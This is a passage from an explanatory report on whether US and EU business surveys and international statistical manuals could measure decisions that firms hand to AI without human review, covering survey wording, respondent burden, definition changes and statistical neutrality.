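One of its drafts is about how much of a firm's AI spending "supported the use of AI agents". This would measure how much firms spend on agents, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to know how much AI spends without supervision. For example, a company could pay $500 a month for an agent that orders $2 million of stock.

The Census Project's *FRN on the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) reported that the Bureau had published a follow-up notice, with comments due by 20 February 2026. It is unclear whether the Bureau took up any of the AI questions. PRIA's *Census Bureau Refreshes Business Money Quiz for 2026 Efficiency*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, lists questions that the Bureau was removing, including those on leased employees and research spending, so the Foundation was asking for more questions while the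 survey was getting shorter.

Other agencies have more influence than commenters. The Small Business Administration asked the Bureau to add a question on extreme weather to the BTOS core, and the Bureau proposed one with 13 kinds of weather event to choose from. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration sought approval for 61 questions in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate (*2025 Internet Use Survey Information Collection*, 2025). Agencies that sponsor extra questions normally pay for them, much as two universities paid for most of the 2021 management survey. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which runs the Annual Business Survey jointly with the Bureau, would be a natural sponsor for a question on AI and decisions because the survey already covers new technologies.

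Congress can require a survey or press an agency for data. Rural Health Information Hub's *NTIA* (2026) reports that NTIA revised its internet questions in September 2026, partly in response to congressional concerns and directives. Bills on AI data have been about jobs. FedScoop reports that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced one in May 2026 that would have the Department of Labor publish combined workforce data. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes several measures to improve understanding of how AI affects the labour market. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but expected it to stall, because House Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

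The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year. The whole BTOS costs about 2% of that, so the centre could easily afford to pay the Census Bureau to ask businesses which decisions they leave to AI.

### What OMB has already let through

OMB has approved questions on AI use, generative AI, lost jobs and automated tasks. The management survey is a closer precedent because it covers factories' spending limits and their reliance on AI. A question on whether AI may spend money without an employee's permission would combine two subjects that OMB has already approved.

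Approved questions are not a fair sample of the questions agencies consider, however, because agencies may drop those they expect to cause trouble before OMB sees them. No agency appears to have submitted a question on delegated decisions, so OMB has not had the chance to reject one. The Act could still have discouraged such a question at the drafting stage.

There is one documented case of burden keeping a question out. While preparing the second AI supplement, the Bureau considered asking about specific applications of AI within each business function, presumably tasks such as handling refunds within customer service. It left the question out to keep the burden manageable. That was a loss, because a list of applications would have been the obvious place to ask who makes the final decision.

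But the Bureau made room for other questions in the same request. It had planned to cut the core form from 26 questions to 16, then decided to keep most of the ten it had meant to drop, including those on current and future demand, because the economy was changing quickly. It noted that the core would still take less than 10 minutes. The burden rules probably limit how many questions the Bureau asks about AI, but the Bureau chooses which ones. No federal agency or member of Congress appears to have asked it to find out whether people or AI make the decisions.

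## Whether European law and international manuals keep the question out

A law that the European Commission renews each July sets the AI questions that every EU country must ask its businesses. Anyone who wanted to add a required question about who makes the decisions would have to persuade Eurostat and the national statistical offices at least a year before any business answered it. But countries can also ask their own questions, and some do.

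### From a draft to a survey

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is the permanent framework for business statistics. It covers firms' use of information and communication technologies (ICT) but leaves the Commission to set the yearly list of AI questions in an implementing regulation, a legal act that fills in the details of a broader one. The list consists of variables, such as whether a firm uses speech recognition. Every country must send Eurostat figures for the mandatory variables and can choose whether to send them for the optional ones.

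Eurostat and the member states make most of the choices before the legal text exists. According to *Recent developments in the EU survey on ICT usage and e-commerce* (Kamińska, 2021), a set of slides by a Eurostat official, Eurostat consults data users each year and discusses the questionnaire with the member states in working groups and task forces. They try to keep up with policy and technology while leaving enough questions unchanged to track trends. Eurostat then writes a model questionnaire, which national offices translate and adapt.

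The European Statistical System Committee, which represents the member states' statistical offices, gives its opinion on the draft regulation. The table traces the survey for 2026. Its early dates come from Europalov's *Europeisk næringslivsstatistikk* (2025), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, and most of the later ones come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025).

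| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The Commission publishes a draft and invites comments until 7 May |
| 20 June 2025 | The draft appears in a public register with the committee's approval |
| 3 July 2025 | The Commission adopts the regulation and publishes it the next day |
| 24 July 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| Usually the first half of 2026 | National offices collect the answers |
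| 5 October 2026 | Deadline for sending the data to Eurostat |
| 5 November 2026 | Deadline for reports on the quality of the data |
| December 2026 | Eurostat's target for publishing the results |

That is 20 months from draft to results, not counting the earlier meetings. The US Census Bureau, by contrast, once got new questions for its monthly household survey approved in 31 days.

The Commission adopted the list for 2027 on 13 July 2026 and published it the next day, according to Europalov's *Europeisk næringslivsstatistikk* (2026). A new mandatory question therefore could not appear before the 2028 survey. If the Commission kept to its usual calendar, the draft list for that survey would come out in spring 2027 and the first results in December 2028.

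### How much room there is

Kamińska puts the survey's limit at 73 questions. The 2026 regulation has 72 mandatory variables and 41 optional ones, so if each mandatory variable counts as one question, there was room for only one more. The 2027 list has about 70 mandatory variables, which leaves room for about three. Anyone proposing five mandatory questions about refunds, credit, prices, payments and job applicants would probably have to say which existing questions to drop.

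AI accounts for 32 of the survey's 113 variables for 2026. Eight of the optional variables cover reasons why a firm doesn't use AI, such as cost or ethical concerns. A question about decisions handed to AI could replace one of these without making the survey longer.

Adding a question for AI users only would take enterprises little time. The 2025 survey sampled 157,000 enterprises (Eurostat, 2025). At a use rate of 20%, about 31,000 of them would see the question, and if all of them answered, each minute it took would add about 520 hours across the EU. When Eurostat last measured how long the questionnaire took, in 2010, the average was 40 minutes, ranging from under 20 to over 80 across countries.

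### Ways around the list

The pandemic arrived in 2020, after the Commission had settled the survey questions. Eurostat wanted to know how far firms had moved to remote work and online sales and could not wait for the next regulation, so it wrote a common set of questions for the 2021 survey and let countries decide whether to use them. Kamińska reports that sixteen member states expressed interest. Some of the others already had their own questions or had finished their questionnaires.

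Eurostat did something similar in 2025, when it prepared questions on web purchases for countries that wanted comparable figures. These questions were not part of the model questionnaire. The framework regulation also allows pilot studies, which national offices carry out voluntarily when the Commission sees a need for new data, according to the summary in legalblog.ie's *Business Statistics [EU]*. Later additions to the regulation must not impose significant extra cost or burden on businesses or statistical offices.

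A country can also add its own questions. The *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, includes questions on electronic purchases, the total cost of cloud computing, and whether web customers are in Ireland, elsewhere in the EU or further away. None of these was on the EU list for 2026. The cost of cloud computing and the location of customers are on the list for 2027, though Ireland may not have influenced this.

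European law doesn't stop a statistical office from asking whether people or AI make the decisions. Ireland could have asked in 2026, and any group of countries could agree on common wording for 2027 if Eurostat or one of them drafted it in time.

### What Irish and Norwegian firms were asked in 2026

The Irish form and Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) have the same main AI question. (Norway is outside the EU but takes part in the survey.) Firms say whether they use any of eight kinds of AI:

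- analysing written text;
- turning speech into text;
- generating text, speech or computer code;
- generating pictures, video or sound;
- recognising objects or people in images;
- machine learning for data analysis;
- "automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making";
- moving machines through "autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings", as in self-driving vehicles.

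The last two sound closest to delegated decision authority, but neither measures it. The item on workflows and decisions combines two different things with an "or". Cedar, the invented European wholesaler, has AI that settles refunds alone and AI that recommends credit decisions to staff, and it would tick this item once for both. Its answer would still be yes if staff took back control of refunds, because of the credit recommendations, or if the software took over credit decisions as well. A firm whose software only copies invoices into a spreadsheet could tick the same item, since that automates a workflow without deciding anything.

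The item on machines includes the words "autonomous decisions", but they are decisions about movement. A pallet truck that steers around a fallen box decides where to go next without committing the company's money or determining what a customer gets. A warehouse could therefore buy 50 such trucks and hand over no more authority than if they were ordinary ones. Birch's refund software does make decisions about money and customers, but it would not qualify for this item because it moves nothing.

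The definition of AI above the question mentions systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy". As on the American form, there is no question about whether the respondents' own AI makes decisions.

Neither questionnaire has an item on AI agents, and neither do the EU lists for 2026 and 2027. The nearest examples are chatbots and "business virtual assistants", which the forms describe as helping with tasks such as drafting documents. A firm whose agent orders stock could tick the workflow item, but so could many firms without an agent.

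### The purposes come close to a list of decisions

Firms that use AI then answer seven questions on what they use it for, with examples under each. These examples are a surprisingly close match for the five kinds of decision in the earlier draft question about who settles most cases.

| Decision in the draft question | Closest example in the 2026 forms | Purpose it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and complaints | Chatbots for customer support | Marketing or sales |
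| Credit for customers | Credit scoring (Norway only) | Production or service processes |
| Prices for individual customers | Price optimisation, personalised offers | Marketing or sales |
| Payments to suppliers | Invoice processing | Accounting, controlling or finance |
| Rejecting job applicants | Screening candidates | Business administration or management |

Each purpose gets only a single yes or no, so a hotel that uses AI to group its customers by age and another whose software sets every room price overnight would both say yes to marketing or sales. The administration item is even broader, because it covers drafting a letter, forecasting sales and screening job candidates.

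The wording also tends to imply that a person decides. Under finance, one example is machine learning that "helps to make financial decisions". A respondent whose software makes those decisions itself would probably still tick the box, and the results would not show the difference.

Norway also asked two questions that were optional under the EU list and that Ireland left out. The first was whether the firm uses AI to process data on individuals, such as job applicants or customers. The second was whether it has any measures to check the results for bias, for instance against a particular sex or religion. The bias question is the only one about controlling what AI does to people, but the checks it describes are mostly tests of the model and its training data. A bank could run such a test every quarter and still let the model refuse loans without human review.

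### A distinction the survey used to make

The EU survey once came closer to asking whether a person or a machine does something. In a 2020 question reproduced by Kamińska, firms answered separately whether they had a customer chat service "where a person replies to customers" and one where "a chatbot or virtual agent" replies.

By 2025 this distinction had disappeared, at least in Luxembourg. In that year's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025) from STATEC, the national statistical office, firms say whether their website has a chat service where "a chatbot, virtual agent or a person" replies. The EU list for 2027 also has only one item on chat services.

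A chatbot can reply without deciding anything, for example by giving the opening hours. Still, this question helps show what firms can report. It listed the human and the machine side by side in plain words, and many respondents could have checked their answer by opening their own website. A question on refunds could use the same form, with one line for refunds that a person approves and another for refunds that software grants or refuses alone.

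### What the survey has found

In 2025, 19.95% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees or self-employed workers used AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the earlier shares as 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023 and 13.5% in 2024.

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (2025) reports that 42% of businesses in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania. The most common use was analysing written text, at 11.8% of all enterprises. That figure gives little indication of how much authority the software had, since a program that reads customers' complaints might summarise them for a clerk or reject them itself.

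The longer list of technologies may also account for a little of the growth. The 2021 list had seven kinds of AI, and a firm that used AI only to make pictures had no obvious item to tick. The 2026 forms have an eighth item for that use.

The European survey is a better place than the BTOS to ask about delegation, for two reasons. First, firms in some countries have to answer. Luxembourg can fine firms between €251 and €2,500 for refusing or for deliberately giving false information. Second, STATEC, Luxembourg's statistics office, asks for a better-informed respondent than the accountant at the invented insurance company. It wants the ICT manager or a senior colleague to fill in the form, and "in any case" not someone who only does accounting, and it warns that this person may need to consult other departments. An ICT manager would usually know which systems can act without approval, but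 may not know whether the credit team reads the cases a system approves.

The survey's main weakness is that it largely omits banks and insurers. Eurostat says it has not covered the financial sector since 2014, though countries had the option to include it in 2026. The Commission told countries to add credit scoring to the examples only if they covered financial firms, so Norway, whose form has that example, presumably covered them. The list for 2027 no longer mentions the sector. Lending is one of the most obvious places to look for delegated decisions, and only a separate survey, like the one by British regulators, would cover it.

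### What changes in 2027

The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1566 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of the new list, keeps the eight kinds of AI. It makes the seven purposes mandatory, so every country will have to send figures on AI used for marketing, finance and the other purposes. The questions on how a firm acquired its AI appear to have become optional.

The two items on personal data and bias have been replaced by an optional one on whether the firm has documents setting out instructions, practices or procedures for using AI. Eurostat seems to have reused the wording of a similar question about ICT security documents in the 2022 survey.

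A firm would answer yes to the new item if its rules required a manager to sign every refund, but also if they only told staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot. It would also answer yes if a one-page policy gave AI the authority to settle all claims under €500, since that policy is a document on the use of AI. A company's rules could say who must approve what, but a yes to this item doesn't show whether they do.

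A follow-up question would be easy to add. In the 2022 survey, firms with security documents had to say when they had last updated them. Firms with AI rules could likewise say whether those rules require a person to approve any decisions before they take effect. That would measure formal rules and not what staff do, but respondents could answer by checking the document.

### Why the Commission asks about uptake

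The survey's questions follow from its purpose. In the opening lines of both regulations, the Commission explains that it needs the data to monitor the EU's digital targets for 2030, including how many businesses use AI. One target is for 75% of EU enterprises to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by then. Birch and Alder would count equally towards it if they were European firms with ten employees each. Measuring progress towards the target doesn't require knowing who settles Birch's refunds.

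This goal leads Eurostat to ask why firms don't use AI and how they obtain it, since officials who want more uptake can act on the answers. But the list for 2026 also included questions on bias, which had little to do with uptake. So the survey can cover concerns about how firms use AI, at least through optional questions for a year or two.

The survey's designers also have practical worries. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a slide deck for a symposium of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists several. Many products are now marketed as containing AI, AI is hard to tell apart from ordinary algorithms, and respondents struggle with the technical terms. Improving the questions also makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next.

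Comparability is a good reason not to rewrite the item on workflows and decisions. Splitting it into "automating" and "assisting" would create a series break, a point after which a statistic can't be compared with earlier values. Eurostat could avoid this by leaving the item unchanged and adding a follow-up question for firms that tick it.

### Three international manuals

Statisticians in different countries also rely on manuals that define shared concepts. If surveys could ask only about topics already in a manual, that could explain why official statistics don't count the decisions handed to AI. The table covers the three most relevant manuals.

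| Manual | Who revises it | Editions | AI | Place for decision authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of National Accounts | UN, IMF, World Bank, OECD and Eurostat | 1953, 1968, 1993, 2008, 2025 | A type of computer software, shown separately | None for software |
| Oslo Manual on innovation | OECD and Eurostat | 1992, 1997, 2005, 2018 | Mentioned as a digital technology | New ways of organising decisions count as innovation |
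| OECD model survey on business ICT use | OECD, with national statistical offices | Early 2000s, 2005, mid-2010s | No set of AI questions | None |

The System of National Accounts is the manual behind GDP. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025, 17 years after the previous one, and most countries will need several more years to apply it. Under the new rules, countries should show AI investment separately within software investment. Kulveit and colleagues want to know AI's share of GDP, and this figure would help a little. It would show what firms spend on AI systems but not how much of their output comes from those systems.

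Decisions matter in the national accounts, but they always belong to what the manual calls an institutional unit. This is a household, company or public body that can own assets, take economic decisions and be legally responsible for them. If Birch's software orders 500 pairs of shoes, the accounts record a purchase by Birch, just as if the owner had placed the order. The manual also defines control as the power to determine a company's general policy. Statisticians use this definition to decide, for example, whether a company belongs to the public sector. Software can't control a company in this sense because it isn't an institutional unit.

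This is sensible for measuring GDP, since the value of the shoes doesn't depend on who chose them. But it means the accounts will never show delegation unless a survey collects it separately. Editions of the manual have been 15 to 25 years apart, so there may not be another chance to change it before the 2040s.

The Oslo Manual comes closest to having a place for the question. It counts a new way of organising responsibilities and decision-making within a firm as a kind of business innovation. In the EU's innovation survey, which follows the manual, firms report whether they have introduced new methods of this kind. Birch could say yes in the year its software took over refunds, but so could a firm that let its shop managers set their own prices, or one that took that power away from them. A firm that had let software decide for ten years would say no, since nothing was new. Statisticians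 could add a question to the survey on whether the new method gave any decisions to software, without changing the manual.

The OECD model survey is a set of recommended questions for countries that want comparable figures on ICT. A question on AI decisions could reach countries outside Europe through this survey, but its last full revision came before most statistical offices asked about AI. Eurostat's yearly model questionnaire is now much more up to date.

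### Which came first, the question or the definition

The history of AI questions suggests that statistical offices don't have to wait for international guidance. The US Census Bureau asked firms about machine learning and machine vision in its 2018 survey, before the OECD's member countries agreed on a definition of an AI system in May 2019.

In Europe the order was less clear. The 2020 survey had no general question about AI, only items on chatbots, robots and machine learning for analysing large data sets, scattered over three parts of the form. The 2021 survey introduced a dedicated set of AI questions under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1030* of 15 July 2020. By then the OECD definition was a year old. Eurostat's wording, with systems that "predict, recommend or decide, with varying levels of autonomy", is close enough to the OECD's to suggest that Eurostat borrowed from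 it.

So an agreed definition may have helped Eurostat bring its AI questions together, but both offices started without one. Similarly, several countries had already run innovation surveys in the 1980s, and the first edition of the Oslo Manual drew on what they had learned.

Starting early has made the Bureau's later figures on AI use hard to compare with those from 2018. Figures from two countries that asked about delegation in different ways would be even harder to compare, because Cedar's share by value depends so heavily on how a statistician treats recommendations that staff accept. This is a reason to agree on the wording first, but that doesn't require an international manual. Some 30 countries already use the same questions from Eurostat's model questionnaire, and it could include an optional module on who decides for countries willing to try it.

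## Whether AI definitions are stable enough to build on

A European module on who decides could go ahead without an international manual, but it would still need a definition of AI. The US experience suggests that the definition may not last long. The Census Bureau reworded its main AI question twice in less than a year, and the published answers shifted both times.

### Relevant or comparable

If a statistical agency updates a survey question, it can't say how much has changed since the last version, but if it never updates the question, it may end up measuring something few people still care about. PRB's *2019 American Community Survey Includes Changes*, an explainer from a population research organisation, describes this conflict in the Census Bureau's large household survey. Clearer wording can raise response rates, but people who study trends lose out if the new estimates no longer match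 the old ones. The Bureau therefore typically takes about five years to revise that survey and tests each new question first. That may be too slow for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Bureau first reworded its AI question.

A definition's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The BTOS definition of AI depends on which tasks "normally" require human intelligence. Postal services have used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1990s, so few people would now say that this normally requires a person. A firm could use the same software for ten years and truthfully report using AI at the start but not at the end.

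The best remedy is to ask the old and new versions of a question side by side. Before the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the questions behind the unemployment rate in 1994, a separate sample of households answered the new version for 18 months. Early results suggested the new questions would raise the rate by about half a percentage point, though later analysis found a much smaller effect.

The BTOS could easily overlap the two wordings without asking anyone an extra question. The Bureau expects about 26,500 responses every two weeks, and it could send each wording to a random half of the sample. If 10% said yes to one version and 17% to the other, the 7-point difference would have a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points, or somewhat more after accounting for survey weights.

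With an overlap, a statistician can link the two series by adjusting the old figures to the new level, but the result depends on the method. The old question's first result, from September 2023, was 3.7% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Multiplying it by 17/10 gives 6.3%, while adding 7 points gives 10.7%. The rate had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, so AI use almost quadrupled in three years by the first method and slightly more than doubled by the second. An overlap in 2025 could not be used to determine which is right, because it would not measure how many firms used AI only outside production in 2023.

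If an agency changes its definition of AI without collecting data under both definitions for a time, it has to declare a series break. It publishes the old and new figures separately and warns people not to compare them.

### From "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions"

The share of businesses using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old "producing goods or services" wording, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. On 17 November the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions" and kept the same examples of AI. The first result under the new wording was 17.3%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied.

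Part of the 7-point jump came from growth during the government shutdown, which interrupted the survey for more than six weeks. Under the new wording, the rate rose by 7.3 points over the next 46 weeks, or about 0.3 points per round. At that pace, growth during the gap would explain about one point of the jump, and the new wording would explain about six.

The Bureau had good reasons for the change, drawn from interviews with respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes its explanation. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others first said no, but later in the interview turned out to use AI for hiring, accounting or project management, or through tools built into other software. Alder, the accounting practice that drafts emails with AI, could easily have answered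 no to the old question.

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, also reports an objection from inside the Bureau. He says an unnamed economist who worked on the survey told him that the change meant starting over and losing the ability to track the growth in AI use from 2023 to 2025. Kharazian welcomed the new wording, having argued for nearly a year that the old figure was too low. Ramp sells expense software and publishes a competing measure based on business spending. That measure stood at 46.6% in December 2025.

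Asking firms the old, narrow question alongside broader ones would have answered the objection, and the Census Bureau came close to doing so. Its 2025 plan for testing the second AI supplement described the core questions as unchanged, while the supplement would cover AI use in all business functions, so firms would have answered both on the same form. The comparison would have been rough, because the supplement's detailed questions cover six months rather than two weeks. But the Bureau introduced the new core wording on the same day as the supplement, so no firm answered the old core question alongside it.

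### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The second change came from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September. According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order does not name survey forms, but the Bureau cited it when it changed the BTOS.

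Since 19 October, businesses have had to say whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function. IBTimes UK reports businesses' answers from before and after the change.

| Answer | Last round with "AI" | First round with "SI" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% | −0.4 |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% | −3.9 |
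| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% | +4.3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in "Do not know". With about 20,000 responses, random variation would normally move a share of this size by less than half a point. The new name is the obvious possible cause, but its effect can't be isolated from these figures.

One reason is that the examples in the question also changed. Willison quotes the old list (machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition) from a December 2025 Bureau announcement, and the quite different list on the October 2026 form. The Bureau may have switched lists when it changed the name, or some months earlier. If it did both at once, confusion about the new examples could explain part of the rise.

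The two rounds also involved different businesses, so the fairest comparison is with the same group's answers 12 weeks earlier. In Kent Applied's table, the "yes" share for the group that first saw "SI" had risen by 2.4 points over those 12 weeks, compared with rises of 3.2, 2.1 and 3.1 points in the three rounds before the name changed. The small fall in "yes" from one round to the next therefore looks like ordinary variation between groups. Comparing the group's "Do not know" answers in the same way would show whether it had always been less certain.

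The fall in "no" answers doesn't quite fit the simplest explanation of the name's effect either. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses people, so an owner who took it that way would know that her chatbot didn't qualify and would tick "no". Perhaps people who had been sure they didn't use AI were unsure what the government now meant.

The earlier rewording is also a reason for caution. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reports that 6.5% of companies were unsure in a round with the old "goods or services" wording. By the last rounds of 2025, the share was 10–11%, according to Allen's Federal Reserve note. "Do not know" answers had therefore already risen by about 4 points around an earlier change that did not affect the name. Respondents may hesitate when a familiar question looks different. If so, some of the latest rise should fade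 as they get used to the new version.

The next release, on 19 November, put the "yes" share at 25.0%, the highest so far. This is some evidence that the new name has not put off firms that know they use AI. But Kent Applied's table covers only "yes" answers, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty lasted. The Bureau's announcement, as carried by Newsroom America, does not mention the wording. The Bureau's data files also don't state whether results before and after the change are comparable, according to an analysis that IBTimes UK cites. Kent Applied drew a break in the line on its own judgment.

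Asking half the sample about "AI" and half about "SI" would settle the matter, but the order probably prevents this by requiring agencies to use the new term as far as the law allows.

A third change could follow. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal briefing, explains that the order changes only the name. "SI" keeps the legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. If a new law covered only those systems and the Bureau followed it, a shop with simple forecasting software might have to change its answer on AI use from yes to no.

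### How the examples have changed

The examples in American surveys have moved from types of technology to things a business might do with them.

| Survey | Examples or listed technologies |
|---|---|
| 2018 Annual Business Survey (the five technologies that researchers later classed as AI) | Automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition |
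| BTOS, until at least December 2025 | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition |
| BTOS, October 2026 | Data analysis; generative AI for marketing, product design or coding; virtual agents for customer service; forecasting or pricing; computer vision for quality control |

Generative AI was missing from the BTOS examples for three years after ChatGPT appeared. A shop owner who used it to write adverts had to work out that it counted as "natural language processing". The new list is easier for her because most owners know whether they use software for pricing, even if they don't know how it works.

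However, the October list may also lead to wrong answers. Hotels have used pricing software based on fixed formulas for decades. A hotel manager who sees "pricing" among the examples could now tick yes for a system the Bureau wouldn't count as AI. The BLS had similar trouble in 2017 with respondents who compared their jobs with the examples and ignored the definition.

### A question about who decides may not need the word "AI"

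A question about delegation could avoid these problems by not mentioning AI. For example, statistical agencies could ask, "Between [date] and [date], did this business refuse any refund, loan or job application that no employee had looked at?" Birch would say yes and Alder would say no, however the government defined AI at the time. The respondent wouldn't have to know whether the software used machine learning or a list of rules. The answers might therefore stay comparable through changes in definition that would make AI use rates incomparable.

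The Bureau would have to ask every business, because it could no longer screen out firms that don't use AI. Respondents would spend about four times as many hours in total on the question as they would if only AI users saw it. That is still a modest burden for a series that stays comparable when the definition of AI changes.

The more serious problem is that the results would mix AI with older software, such as the fixed formulas that some lenders use to reject applicants. This is partly an advantage for someone worried about human influence, since no person considers the applicant in either case. If AI lets firms automate decisions that fixed rules could never handle, the total should rise. But Kulveit and colleagues want to know AI's share, and that requires at least a follow-up question on whether the software was AI.

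### Or it may inherit every problem

A follow-up like that still depends on the definition of AI. If Birch's supplier replaced its fixed refund rules with an AI model in a routine update, the owner might not notice and would keep reporting fixed rules. Another supplier could start advertising its old rules as "AI", and its customers would report a new transfer of authority when none had taken place.

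The three questions drafted earlier would have a worse problem. Only firms that say they use AI would see them, so any change to the main question would change who answers them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms report using AI, and 10 of those 100, or 10%, let it decide something. The agency then widens its wording, and 80 more firms say yes, most of which only use AI to polish letters. If two of the 80 delegate decisions, the share falls to 12 out of 180, or 6.7%, although no firm has changed what it does. The share of all firms known to delegate rises from 1% to 1.2%.

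Something similar may already have happened to the Bureau's question about jobs. Tabarrok compares the two AI supplements, in which 2.6% reported lower employment because of AI in the winter of 2023–24 and 2.0% two years later, and takes this as a sign that little has changed. But about 5% of firms used AI at the time of the first supplement and about 18% at the time of the second, partly because of the broader wording. If the percentages describe firms that use AI, the share of all firms reporting lower employment because of it rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%. Either trend could be misleading, because the firms first counted as AI users in November 2025 were probably different from those already counted.

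Screening also excludes firms that don't know whether they use AI. In the first round with the new name, these 13.9% of businesses would not have reached a question about who decides, though some may have software that already makes decisions.

The definition of AI in a survey can also influence what firms report about delegating decisions. In a survey of firms that the OECD ran with the consultancy BCG and the business school INSEAD, respondents first read that AI takes actions "with some degree of autonomy" and can predict, recommend or decide. A firm that takes the wording about autonomy literally might leave out software that only gives advice. The remaining AI users would then be more likely to delegate because the definition had excluded the others. The BTOS definition lists "decision-making" among the tasks AI can perform, so a respondent might tick "AI decided" because she has just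 read that AI can make decisions.

Surveys would limit the damage by first asking about decisions made without human review, without mentioning "AI", and using the term only in a follow-up question. The October 2026 name change would then have disrupted only the follow-up, and the main series could have continued.

The main question would still need updating. A list of refunds, loans and job applications leaves out AI agents that buy supplies, and in a few years it may leave out something more important. An agency could keep the original items word for word, add new ones underneath and publish results for each item separately. The meaning of "employee" may be harder to keep stable. If a manager lets an AI assistant approve purchases through her account, the company's records will show that she approved them, and the agency will have to decide whether a person reviewed the purchases.

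## Whether measuring human influence would breach statistical neutrality

Government statisticians are supposed to describe a country without taking sides in its debates. People disagree about whether AI is taking influence away from humans, so a statistical agency might hesitate to ask about it even if it had a clear, stable question.

### What the neutrality rules require

The broadest rules are the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), which the UN's Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. European offices follow the *European Statistics Code of Practice*. Eurostat's 2025 notice marking the Code's 20th anniversary links to the 2017 edition. In the United States, the Trust Regulation, published in the Federal Register in October 2024, sets out statistical agencies' duties under a 2018 law.

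| Rules | Choosing topics | Wording and methods |
|---|---|---|
| UN principles | Statistics must have practical use, and agencies must publish them impartially | Agencies decide on strictly professional grounds |
| European Code | Statistics must meet users' needs, and offices must consult users | Heads of statistical offices decide, and offices test questionnaires before using them |
| US Trust Regulation | The agency decides the content of its statistics after consulting its parent department and, as it sees fit, Congress and others | The agency decides |

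None of the three bans any subject. They treat the wording of questions as part of a survey's methods and leave it to statisticians. The clause most likely to cause trouble for a question about human influence is the American requirement that agencies publish statistics "without limitation or selection to promote a particular policy position or group interest".

The 2018 law also lists relevance among agencies' four duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a handbook for American agencies, gives relevance to policy and society equal standing with independence from political influence. An agency that avoided every subject people argue about would fail in its duty to be relevant. Agencies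 may analyse data but "do not advocate policies or take partisan positions", according to the abstract of an earlier edition of the handbook, in The Living Library's *principles and practices for a federal statistical agency*.

### Why a survey of human influence could take sides

The word "disempowerment" implies harm. A survey that asked how much influence people had lost to AI would assume that they had lost some and were worse off for it. But Birch's customers may feel they have gained if the software pays them in two minutes when the clerk used to take nine days.

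Neutral wording doesn't fully answer this objection, because an agency also takes a position when it chooses what to count. Suppose the Census Bureau published the share of refunds that no employee had approved, but nothing about how quickly or fairly shops handled them. Readers would see human involvement fall every quarter but none of the benefits. The main people asking for such a figure, Kulveit and colleagues among them, already think the trend is dangerous. A critic could fairly say the agency had selected a statistic to promote that group's position.

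Firms might also refuse to answer, since the BTOS is voluntary. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 firms that use AI, 100 let it make decisions without approval. If one firm in ten responds, about 10 of the 100 answers come from firms that delegate, and the published share is correct at 10%. If the question's tone puts off half of those 10 firms, only 5 of 95 answers come from firms that delegate. The share then falls to 5.3%, understating the delegation the survey's designers were worried about. Firms that gave up halfway through the form would also be missing from the figures on sales and hiring.

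### How the crime survey separates the worry from the question

Governments measure many things because people worry about them, including poverty, food insecurity and crime. The US National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Census Bureau carries out for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, shows how an agency can word a survey without expressing that worry.

Interviewers ask people aged 12 and over about specific events in the previous six months, such as whether anyone stole something from them or attacked them with a weapon. They tell people to mention an incident even if the respondent isn't sure it was a crime. For each incident, they ask what happened, including whether the offender had a weapon and whether anyone was hurt. Statisticians later use those details to decide whether the incident counts as a robbery, an assault or something else, so respondents never have to agree that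 they were victims of crime.

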